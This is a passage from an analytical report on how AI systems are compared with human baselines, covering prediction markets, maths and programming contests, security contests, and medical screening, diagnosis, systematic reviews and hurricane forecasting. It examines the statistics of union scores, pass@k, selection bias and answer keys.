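These differences are small and come from few events. The Federal Reserve holds eight regular meetings a year, so the July test covered only about 14 decisions. If the market price implies a 92 per cent chance of a cut and the cut happens, the market's Brier score is 0.0064, and a perfect forecast improves on that by less than 0.01. A forecast of 100 per cent would get the worst possible score, 1, if the Fed did not cut.

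Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers can't avoid following the market when it overreacts to news. This is true of a system that follows the trackers closely, but not of AI forecasting in general. In tests on liquid markets, the AIA Forecaster could not look up prices, and its forecasts contained information that the prices lacked.

### Trading profits as evidence

Profits would answer some of these objections, because a trader has to beat the current price and cover costs. Hindustan Times reports two successes on Kalshi. The AI forecasting company FutureSearch grew a $100,000 portfolio by 6 per cent between June and early September 2026. A developer at its rival Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

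The Preseen result needs to be checked for selection bias, because newspapers write about winners. If all bets are fair, an account's expected value stays the same however its owner bets. The chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million is therefore at most 35 ÷ 1,940,000, or about 1 in 55,000. If a million customers each tried to do this with fair bets, an average of up to about 18 would succeed by luck. But if only a hundred people were betting with specialised AI forecasters, the chance that any of them would succeed by luck is less than 1 in 500.

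The $35 account is fairly good evidence that its owner had some real advantage, because he was already building AI forecasters. It doesn't show how much of that advantage came from the AI's probabilities. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* says that he "used AI tools", but not how much he decided himself. He may also have gained from speed, or from choosing neglected markets with bad prices. Astral Codex Ten notes that an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need several hours to find one good opportunity.

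He told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat the gain, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and because similar systems now compete for the rest. A return of this size depends on starting with a small account and finding enough mispriced contracts before other traders do, so it doesn't measure accuracy across all markets.

FutureSearch's 6 per cent return is less spectacular, and whether luck could explain it depends on how many independent bets produced it. Suppose the company had divided its money equally among 100 unrelated contracts, each costing 70 cents and each a fair bet. The standard deviation of its return would be about 6.5 per cent, so it would gain 6 per cent or more by luck nearly one time in five. With 1,000 such contracts, the standard deviation would be about 2 per cent, and a 6 per cent gain would be unlikely to come from luck alone. Bets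 on related events, such as the price of oil and a war in the Middle East, are not fully independent, so they count as fewer bets.

Studies that follow a fixed group of models are less vulnerable to selection, because they report losses as well as gains. Murphy summarises two such studies. Prediction Arena gave six leading models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, and most of them lost money, with losses on Kalshi of 16 to 31 per cent. In PolyBench, which used about 38,000 Polymarket questions, only two of seven models made a profit. Both studies tested general-purpose models, so specialised systems may do better, but the results make it unlikely that a trader could earn reliable profits just by asking a good model for probabilities.

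### When AI traders help set the price

Market prices in 2026 partly reflect AI forecasts. The Straits Times reports that AI use is spreading rapidly on Kalshi and Polymarket, and Veniamin Veselovsky of Preseen predicts AI systems will soon dominate such sites. A co-founder of Mantic, another start-up, says customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions. Both sell AI forecasts and have a reason to exaggerate their influence, and neither gives a figure for the share of trades that AI makes. But the $1.94 million account shows that people trading with AI can have substantial sums at stake.

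This makes an AI's skill harder to measure. In the earlier example, the AI's forecast was 0.80 and the price was 0.70. If the AI's customers buy until the price reaches 0.80, a researcher who compares the forecast with the price will find that the AI is no more accurate than the market and adds no information beyond the price, even though the AI supplied the information that moved it.

Comparisons over time are also misleading when market prices reflect AI forecasts. AI systems that trail the market by the same margin in 2026 as in 2024 may still have improved a great deal, because the market has improved with them. Alur and colleagues also warn that widely available AI forecasters could make later forecasting in financial markets harder.

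More AI trading does not necessarily make prices more accurate. Many forecasting systems run on the same few models, so their errors may be correlated, and a market full of them could be confidently wrong where a more varied group of traders would not be. Systems that start from the current price and adjust it slightly could also reinforce an existing mistake. People who noticed the mistake could profit from it if they had enough money to move the price back.

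Researchers therefore can't just use today's price to test whether AI beats human traders. They could compare AI forecasts with prices from before AI trading became common, but that brings back the risk of leaks. They could also run a separate market for people who agree not to use AI, but it would probably have fewer traders than the public one and so a less reliable price.

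## Human teams in contests and on test questions

Contest organisers can keep AI out of the human teams, which nobody can do in a public market. They also decide who may enter and set the time limit, permitted tools and prizes. These decisions affect the human baseline, as does the choice of which human score to report.

The average team's score shows what someone would typically get by hiring such a team. The best team's score shows what people can do at their strongest, though it partly reflects luck. The union score, which credits any task that at least one team solved, is never lower than the best team's and is often higher.

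### Epoch AI's mathematics competition

FrontierMath is a benchmark of 300 maths problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate work to problems that challenge Fields Medallists. The research institute Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, held a competition at MIT in 2025 to find out how well people do on it. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes about forty participants. Roughly half were specialists with a graduate degree or working towards a doctorate, and the rest were undergraduates, typically with very strong competition records.

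Epoch formed eight teams of four or five and gave each team 4.5 hours for 23 problems. The teams could search the internet and write code but could not use generative AI or ask outsiders for help. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received a $150 honorarium.

Seven of the problems were general enough for a good undergraduate to attempt. The other 16 needed a specialist in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory. Epoch chose these fields to suit the participants, because it wanted to compare reasoning and a model would otherwise have won on breadth of knowledge alone. Even so, no team had specialists in all four fields.

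The AI was o4-mini-medium, an OpenAI model that led on FrontierMath at the time. The problem counts in the table follow from Epoch's percentages.

| | Problems solved, out of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest teams | 3 | 13% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini-medium, one attempt | 5 | 22% |
| Strongest teams | 6 | 26% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 8 | 35% |

The model finished about half a problem ahead of the average team and one problem behind the strongest. Neither gap is large enough to show much. The model trailed the union score by more, but that score counts eight human attempts at each problem, compared with one by the model.

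### Giving the AI as many attempts

A fairer comparison would be between the union score of eight teams and the model's pass@8. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of *k* tries. If the tries are independent, the Lorge–Solomon formula gives the chance of at least one success when the number of people, *n*, is replaced by the number of tries, *k*.

One attempt at each problem gives very little information about how many a model would solve in eight attempts. If o4-mini-medium always solved the same five problems and no others, its pass@8 would still be 22 per cent. If it had a 22 per cent chance on every problem, its pass@8 would be 1 − 0.78⁸, or 86 per cent. The true figure must have been between these two, and only repeated runs could have shown whether it was above the people's 35 per cent.

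Testers usually run a model more than *k* times, which gives a steadier estimate. If *c* of *n* runs on a task succeed, the chance that *k* runs picked from them include a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* runs out of *a*. With two successes in ten runs, for example, pass@4 is 1 − 70 ÷ 210, or 67 per cent.

A high pass@*k*, like any union score, is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt was right. Epoch could check attempts against an answer key, but a client who got eight different answers from eight teams would not have one. A majority vote would reject the right answer to any problem that only one team had solved.

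Solutions to programming problems are easier to check, because one can run them and see whether they work. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a small Nemotron model scored 291 points on the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils. It scored 468, enough for a gold medal, with a method that generates many different solutions, evaluates them and refines them.

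### Epoch's adjustments, and FrontierMath since then

Epoch thought that the average of 19 per cent was too low, because the teams lacked specialists, and that the union score of 35 per cent was too generous. It put human performance in the competition at 20 to 30 per cent.

Epoch also wanted a human baseline for the whole FrontierMath benchmark, in which only 40 per cent of problems were research-level, compared with 70 per cent in the competition. It therefore weighted the scores for each level of difficulty to match the full benchmark. This raised the average team's score to about 30 per cent and the union score to 52 per cent, and Epoch concluded that the most informative baseline was between 30 and 50 per cent.

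Epoch points out that the weighting is fragile. Only three of the competition's problems were at graduate level, but they made up 40 per cent of the weighted score, so solving one more would add 13 percentage points. The same calculation gave o4-mini-medium about 37 per cent, but it scored 19 per cent on the full benchmark. If the weighting inflated the human scores by the same factor, the corrected human range would be about 15 to 27 per cent.

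These results are now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads on maths benchmarks. The same month, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that the model scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, a harder set of problems that Epoch added after the competition, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The eight teams never attempted Tier 4, so the two results can't be compared directly, but a model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 would be very unlikely to lose to a team that solved six problems out of 23.

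The human scores may also have been slightly wrong from the start. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, describes an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If the competition's problems were typical, about ten of the 23 had an error, though not every error would have changed who got the problem right.

### What "humans solve 100 per cent" means

The ARC-AGI tests are puzzles that their designers intend to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the third version, ARC-AGI-3, as a set of interactive environments that require exploration, planning and memory. The solver also has to discover the goal.

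The reported human score of 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 means that every environment was solved by at least two of the ten people who tried it. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers kept an environment only if at least two people completed every level on their first encounter with it, and sent the others back to be changed. This selection guaranteed the 100 per cent score, which therefore doesn't show that a typical person can solve the whole test.

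This condition guarantees only that the average participant solved at least 20 per cent of the environments. The real average must be higher, since six or more people solved many of them. But an AI that completed half the environments would look 50 points worse than "humans" and might still have solved more environments than many people on the panel.

Some hard environments could also get in by luck. If only one person in ten can solve an environment, the chance that at least two of ten participants will do so is

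1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹,

or about 26 per cent.

The original test, ARC-AGI-1, had no official human panel. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the human scores on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, 97 and 98 per cent, came from two people. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of the public tasks, about ten participants recruited online tried each task, with three attempts each. Of these tasks, 98.8 per cent were solved by at least one participant and over 90 per cent by at least three. From these figures alone, the average participant could have solved anywhere from about 28 per cent of the tasks to nearly all of them.

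A union score is still the right measure for the designers' purpose, which is to show that an untrained person can solve a puzzle. It becomes misleading when reported next to an AI's score as if one person had achieved it. ARC-AGI-3's scoring raises the same problem. It is meant to compare how many actions people and AI systems need, so somebody has to decide whose number of actions counts as the human one.

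### The 2025 programming finals

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is a better source of human team scores, because its teams have trained together and had to win earlier rounds. Each team has three students, who share one computer. At the World Finals in Baku in September 2025, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. Only a completely correct program counted, and teams were ranked by the number of problems solved and then by time. Wrong submissions carried a penalty, according to AI News.

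In a collegiate programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. According to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. The first submission was right for 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. The models could run their code but had no internet access. According to OpenAI, the system received the same PDF as the students, worked under the same time limit and submitted its programs to an official judge (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*).

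Google DeepMind also took part, and its system solved ten problems. In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025), the company says that the system competed remotely, started ten minutes after the students and would have come second. The system solved Problem C, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts, within half an hour, and no human team solved it.

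Since the best team solved the other 11 problems, the union score of all 139 teams was also 11. OpenAI's system therefore did better than all the teams combined, a much stronger result than o4-mini-medium's on FrontierMath. Most teams solved far fewer problems. ACM@UIUC's *UIUC ICPC Triumphs* (2025) reports that the University of Illinois team, the North American champions, solved eight and came 20th.

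Equal time did not mean equal resources, however. Several Gemini agents each proposed solutions, tested them and improved them based on all the attempts, but Lin and Cheng do not say how many agents there were or how much computing power they used. Each human team has three students who share one computer, so they have to take turns typing. ICPC confirmed that Gemini's submitted programs were correct but did not check the system that produced them. Both companies are among ICPC's sponsors, according to Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*.

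### Results from 2026

There is no newer ICPC final to compare with. The organisers had planned the next one for November 2026 in Dubai, but ICPC now lists it for 4 to 9 April 2027. The 2026 programming contests in which AI systems did well were for individuals.

At the AtCoder World Tour Finals, 12 of the world's best programmers competed against an OpenAI system. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human. The human finalists solved at most three of the problems between them. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI also won the other division, in which programmers look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended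 problem, although the organisers had picked a problem they expected to favour people.

At the IOI in August, a larger Nemotron system scored 535.4 out of 600, according to its developers, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. Ginsburg reports that the system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

The AtCoder result is also evidence about teams, though less direct. Pooling the finalists' finished solutions would not have been enough to beat the AI. But 12 people working together from the start might have solved a problem that none of them could solve alone. Similarly, Laughlin's groups were better at cracking codes than their best individuals. Nobody has had AtCoder finalists work together like this.

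### Ranking an AI among security teams

Some contests compare AI with human teams by rank rather than by the share of problems solved. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams look for hidden strings of text, called flags, in deliberately vulnerable software. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports on two such contests from March 2025 that were open to AI agents.

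| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Teams registered | 403 | 8,129 human teams |
| Teams that solved at least one challenge | 158 | 3,994 |
| Best AI agent's result | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 |
| Best AI agent's rank | 20th | 859th |

CAI was the best AI agent in both contests. In Cyber Apocalypse it beat about nine in ten registered teams, but more than half of all those registered solved nothing and may hardly have tried. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, it beat just under four in five. The teams were also small, averaging 2.3 players.

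The choice of tasks and scaffold mattered at least as much as the choice of rivals. The organisers of AI vs. Humans picked challenges that an agent could solve without connecting to other machines, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Code came 21st. A week later it came 2,496th in Cyber Apocalypse, where about two thirds of the challenges required such connections, which its scaffold was not designed to handle.

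Rank also depends on when it is measured. *Cybersecurity AI* (Veas Chavez, del Mundo de Torres and Turiel, 2025) gives CAI two ranks in Cyber Apocalypse, 22nd over three hours and 859th overall. The agent apparently ran for only three hours, while people could keep working for several days, so the overall rank compares a short run with a long effort. The three-hour rank leaves out most of the humans' work.

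*GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that later in 2025 a newer model, GPT-5, faced a stronger field in one of the year's hardest contests and came 25th, ahead of 93 per cent of the human entrants. The world's third-ranked team came 24th and the seventh-ranked team 26th. Their placings make GPT-5's result look better, but they also suggest that rank in a single contest is a rough guide to a team's ability.

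### What a report should disclose

Readers can correct for such differences only if the testers describe them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, lists what a report should say about its human baseline:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the AI's
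- the conditions they worked under, including the resources they could use
- the reason for the choice of human score, if it is neither the average nor the same measure as the AI's

A report without a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

The last item on the list would prevent much of the confusion about union scores, because anyone who prints "humans: 100 per cent" beside a model's single attempt would have to justify it. Epoch's report on its competition meets most of these requirements, so readers can challenge its baseline. AI developers have been less consistent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports on leading models with the standard and found noticeable differences.

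The standard counts participants rather than teams, so readers of a team baseline also need to know how large the teams were, whether the members had worked together before and how they settled disagreements over an answer. It would also help to have each member's score when working alone, which is needed to calculate process loss.

### Why short contests say little about sustained teamwork

A contest team can do well with very little teamwork. The FrontierMath teams had 18 to 22.5 person-hours for 23 problems, or less than one person-hour per problem, so the obvious strategy is to give each problem to whoever knows the field. Participants who answered Epoch's survey spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. ICPC teams have 15 person-hours for 12 problems. They need to coordinate more because they share a computer and can check each other's ideas, but the problems are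 independent, so a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the next.

The judge also checks whether an answer is correct, usually at once, and everyone accepts the verdict. Real teams spend much of their time working this out for themselves. People designing a bridge or rewriting a tax system have to agree on what would count as success, and they may not find out for years whether they achieved it. They also have to explain their work to new colleagues and live with decisions their predecessors made, neither of which comes up in a five-hour contest.

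The short format could be unfair to people as well as to teams. o4-mini-medium took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, and Epoch thinks people might have done much better with more time. It cites research on machine-learning tasks in which AI performance levelled off while people kept improving.

Veas Chavez and colleagues want security contests to switch to having each team attack the others' systems while defending its own. This would test teamwork more, because the situation keeps changing and a team has to decide who defends and who attacks. But testing sustained teamwork would require a project that lasts weeks, with requirements that change halfway through and a member who leaves before the end. Organisers would also need judges, because such a project has no answer key.

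## AI and the standard procedures of institutions

Hospitals and weather services follow standard procedures that outsiders can inspect, with built-in checks such as a second reader or a meeting to settle disagreements. An institution considering an AI learns more by comparing it with the existing procedure than with a single employee, because the AI would change the procedure. But it matters which steps the AI would take over, since it usually takes over only some of them.

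| Standard procedure | What the AI takes over | What decides who was right |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read every mammogram | The second reading, for most women | Biopsies and later cancer diagnoses |
| Doctors work out a difficult diagnosis | Questions, tests and diagnosis in a simulated case | The diagnosis published with the case |
| Two researchers select studies and extract their data | Both tasks | Earlier reviewers' decisions, or a new check of disputed items |
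| Forecasters draw a hurricane's likely track | A forecast that they can also consult | Where the storm went |

### Breast screening

In Germany and many other countries, two radiologists independently read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a consensus meeting or an arbitrator may settle doubtful cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening programmes are short of radiologists, who read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

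The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over some of this reading. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that between April 2021 and December 2022 researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard reading by two radiologists. The software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10.

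The trial compared two radiologists with one or two radiologists who had AI support. No woman got her result from software alone, so the trial can't show how well the software would do by itself.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

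The detection figures come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Ignoring consensus meetings, that would mean about 1.12 readings per woman instead of two, so only around one examination in eight had a second reader.

The evidence on detection took time to build up. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 after the first 80,033 women. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so at that stage the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined.

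Interval cancers are a harder test because screening missed them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define them as cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The rates of 1.55 and 1.76 in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) correspond to about 82 and 93 women. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported reading is not worse than double reading by more than a margin set in advance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further, saying that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12 per cent, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cancers out of 175.

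AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If all of these would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000, but they fell by 0.2. Even allowing for chance, the fall was probably no more than 0.7, so most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening or not at all. The position paper points out that most of them were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and it takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have done harm. The next screening round will provide better evidence, because if AI found these cancers early, fewer should be found in the AI group then.

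The software has also changed since the trial. On Norwegian data, the version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5 per cent. For interval cancers, the share was about 45 per cent with both versions. The upgrade helped with cancers that radiologists already find, but more than half of those they miss would still go to a single reader.

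AJMC quotes the lead author, Jessie Gommers, as saying that the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads, which might shorten waiting times.

### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

The best-known AI study of diagnosis left out far more of the human procedure. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. Each starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for, and makes up plausible results for tests that the file doesn't mention. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

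Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a single model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, another picks the tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the costs and a fifth checks the others' work. The table shows its results with OpenAI's o3, a leading model in mid-2025.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, each alone | 19.9% | $2,963 |
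| o3 without the panel | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft summarised this as four times the accuracy of physicians. But 17 of the 21 physicians in the study were primary care doctors and the other four were hospital generalists, while the cases covered all of medicine. A general practitioner who suspects a rare cancer normally refers the patient to an oncologist, but the physicians in the study could not consult colleagues. They also could not use search engines or other online medical sources, because they might have found the published cases and their answers. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

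These restrictions make the test a reasonable measure of what a generalist knows unaided, but a poor measure of what a hospital can do. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with whole teams of generalists and specialists.

One could partly answer that from the study's data. The physicians gave 764 diagnoses for the 56 cases they worked on, or nearly 14 per case, so it is possible to calculate how often the most common answer was right and how often at least one physician was right (the union score). If each physician had a 20 per cent chance of being right, the Lorge–Solomon formula would put the union score at about 95 per cent, though the real figure must be lower because the cases differ in difficulty.

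The simulated panel also added little to o3's accuracy. It raised it by 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but cut the cost of testing by 40 per cent. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed sanitiser and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

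Every patient in the benchmark was seriously ill, so the study could not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a disease. More than 99 per cent of the women in the MASAI breast-screening trial, which also measured false alarms, had no cancer.

### Groups of physicians, groups of models and mixed groups

Zöller and colleagues did combine doctors' answers. They used 40,762 physician diagnoses from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on written cases. The results below show how often the correct diagnosis was missing from the top five.

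| Who made the list | Right diagnosis missing |
|---|---|
| One physician | 49% |
| One language model | 34% to 54%, depending on the model |
| Five physicians combined | 22% |

Five physicians together missed the diagnosis less often than any single model, although most of the models beat the average physician. A comparison with individual physicians alone would have suggested that most of the models were better than doctors at diagnosis.

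Part of the group's advantage comes from the format. Each model had to name five diseases, while a physician could name as few as one. Five physicians who each name a different disease fill a list that a single physician would leave mostly blank. If each physician missed 49 per cent of diagnoses and their errors were independent, all five would miss only 3 per cent (0.49⁵). The group missed far more than that because some cases are hard for everyone.

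The mixed groups did best. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved its diagnoses more than adding another physician did. When five physicians had all missed the right diagnosis, a single model named it in 17 to 32 per cent of cases, so at least one member of a group of five physicians and one model named it in 82 to 85 per cent of all cases. Correlated errors limit a group of models more than a mixed group, because models tended to choose the same wrong diagnosis as each other, while a physician and a model seldom did.

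The physicians in this study never talked to each other, so it doesn't test a hospital team either. The editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvements as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. They suggest an arrangement that takes less of physicians' time and resembles MASAI's, in which a second physician gives an opinion only if the first disagrees with the models or is unsure.

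### Why agreement with a tumour board is not enough

Microsoft's study left out teams such as tumour boards, in which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists meet to decide how to treat cancer patients. Doctors generally expect such teams to do better than individuals, but *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* found little evidence on how much group-based approaches improve diagnosis.

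The simplest way to compare an AI with a tumour board is to count how often the two recommend the same treatment. This method treats the board's recommendations as correct, so the board scores 100 per cent by definition and the AI can at best equal it. The AI is therefore marked down for recommending a better treatment than the board did, but not for repeating the board's mistakes.

Suppose the AI and the board agree on 90 patients out of 100. They are right or wrong together on those 90, so any difference in accuracy comes from the other ten. With the same agreement score of 90 per cent, the AI could be 10 percentage points more accurate than the board, if it is right about all ten, or 10 points less accurate, if the board is right about all ten.

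A second board would make the number easier to interpret. If the two boards agree on only 85 patients, an AI that agrees with the first on 90 is at least as close to it as other specialists are. That would be good evidence that the AI has learned how boards decide, but it couldn't show that the AI decides better.

To find out whether an AI recommends better treatments than a board of doctors, researchers need to look at the cases where the two disagree and judge them by something other than the board's own decisions. They could show both recommendations to specialists who don't know which came from the AI, although those specialists may share the board's habits. Patients' survival is a more independent measure, but each patient gets only one treatment, so nobody sees what would have happened with the other. The most convincing test would randomly assign patients to the board's or the AI's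 recommendation when the two differ and doctors consider both acceptable.

### Systematic reviews of medical evidence

A systematic review collects and evaluates all the relevant studies on a question, such as whether a drug works. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* describes how two or three researchers typically screen tens of thousands of titles and abstracts, read the promising papers in full and extract the data according to a plan. In medicine this usually takes 10 to 14 months. Two people do the screening and extraction separately and resolve their differences, so that one person's mistake doesn't cause them to miss a study.

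otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* presents a system that gives both jobs to language models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 selects the studies and a second OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, extracts the data. The preprint that reports the tests, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compares it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 papers and 4,495 data points.

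| | otto-SR | Two human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Out of 100 relevant studies, the AI would miss about three and the people about 18. The AI let through slightly more irrelevant studies, which matters less because somebody can remove them later.

Study selection was scored against the original reviewers' decisions, so here too an earlier human judgement defines the right answer. This is less of a problem than with a tumour board, because the AI and the new human reviewers were scored against the same decisions. But the models may have seen the published reviews in training, which would give them an advantage over the human reviewers. The answer key for the data was better, because judges compared the conflicting entries without knowing where each came from.

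The researchers then had otto-SR redo and update a whole issue of reviews from Cochrane, the best-known publisher of systematic reviews in medicine. The issue contained 12 reviews, whose searches returned 146,276 papers. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the additional studies may be newer than the original reviews, but the developers think the original authors missed a median of two studies per review. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost one. If the original authors did miss that many studies, this also casts doubt on using such reviews as an answer key in the first part.

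The developers say that the work took two days and represented about 12 work-years, or one for each review. This figure attracted the most criticism. Price (2025), in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, quotes a report in Nature in which Justin Clark of Bond University objects that the system "only does two of the big tasks of a review". It didn't design the review, search for studies, assess their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. For example, if the two tasks it did, selection and extraction, make up 60 per cent of the labour, the system replaced about seven work-years rather than 12. The estimate also compares two calendar days with years of labour, and leaves out the time people spent checking.

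The preprint's abstract exists in more than one version. One leaves out the work-year estimate, adds a test of risk-of-bias assessment and states that two people reviewed all discrepancies. However, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao's conference abstract from May 2026, repeats the estimate.

Cochrane's experience with AI tools has been less encouraging. In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, Cochrane's editor-in-chief writes that the tools it had tried so far made each review take longer than doing it manually, because both the software and its operator needed long training. The editor also objects that most tools are proprietary, so nobody can check whether one favours trials that suit a particular drug company. The comment doesn't contradict the otto-SR results, since it concerns other users and the whole process, including learning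 to use the tools, but it does suggest that a developer's test is a poor guide to how much time an institution will save at first.

Cochrane has since begun a study of AI tools in real reviews. According to a presentation on the National Academies website, Cochrane received 48 submissions and shortlisted nine, including otto-SR, but ranked Laser AI and Nested Knowledge highest. Cochrane stresses that choosing them is not an endorsement.

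### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasts can be checked against outcomes that no institution controls. The US National Hurricane Center normally issues a forecast every six hours for each Atlantic storm, giving its position and strength up to five days ahead. Its forecasters weigh the latest observations and many computer models, then draw one official track. After the storm, the centre reconstructs the actual path and measures how far each forecast position was from it.

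Google DeepMind launched a public website with experimental cyclone forecasts in June 2025 and shared them with the centre. Early tallies suggest that in the 2025 Atlantic season its forecast tracks were on average closer to the storms' actual paths than the official forecasts and those of the leading physics-based models. But the season had only 13 named storms. A storm that lasts ten days can produce 40 forecasts, but they share many of the same errors, so they provide much less evidence than 40 independent tests would.

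A fair comparison must also account for timing. Forecasters have to publish before many models finish running, so they often use a model's previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position. A newer run would draw on information that the forecasters lacked, so comparing it with the official forecast would be unfair.

The harder problem is that the forecasters could see DeepMind's track before they drew their own. Suppose the AI puts a storm 60 miles too far east, the other models put it 100 miles too far west, and the forecasters choose the midpoint. The official forecast misses by only 20 miles and beats the AI, but without the AI it would have missed by 100. The difference between the AI's error and the official error therefore doesn't measure how much the AI or the forecasters contributed. The same problem arises when AI traders are compared with a market price they helped to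 set.

One remedy is to have forecasters record their own track before they see the AI's. Another is to compare the official track with a fixed formula that averages all the models, including the AI. If the formula is just as accurate, the forecasters' judgement adds no accuracy. If the AI alone is more accurate than the official track, the forecasters probably gave the AI too little weight, which would be understandable in its first season.

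The official track also has to meet needs that the error score doesn't measure. Forecasters avoid large swings from one forecast to the next, because a coastal town can't evacuate, return and evacuate again as the models' predictions change. This caution can make the official track somewhat less accurate.

### Responsibility for errors, appeals and rare cases

An AI can match what an institution produces without being able to take over its duties. A breast screening programme decides which women need further tests, but it also has to investigate missed cancers and explain its decisions to patients. A woman who thinks her mammogram was misread can ask for another radiologist to look at it. If software had made the decision alone, somebody with the authority to act on her complaint would still have to hear it.

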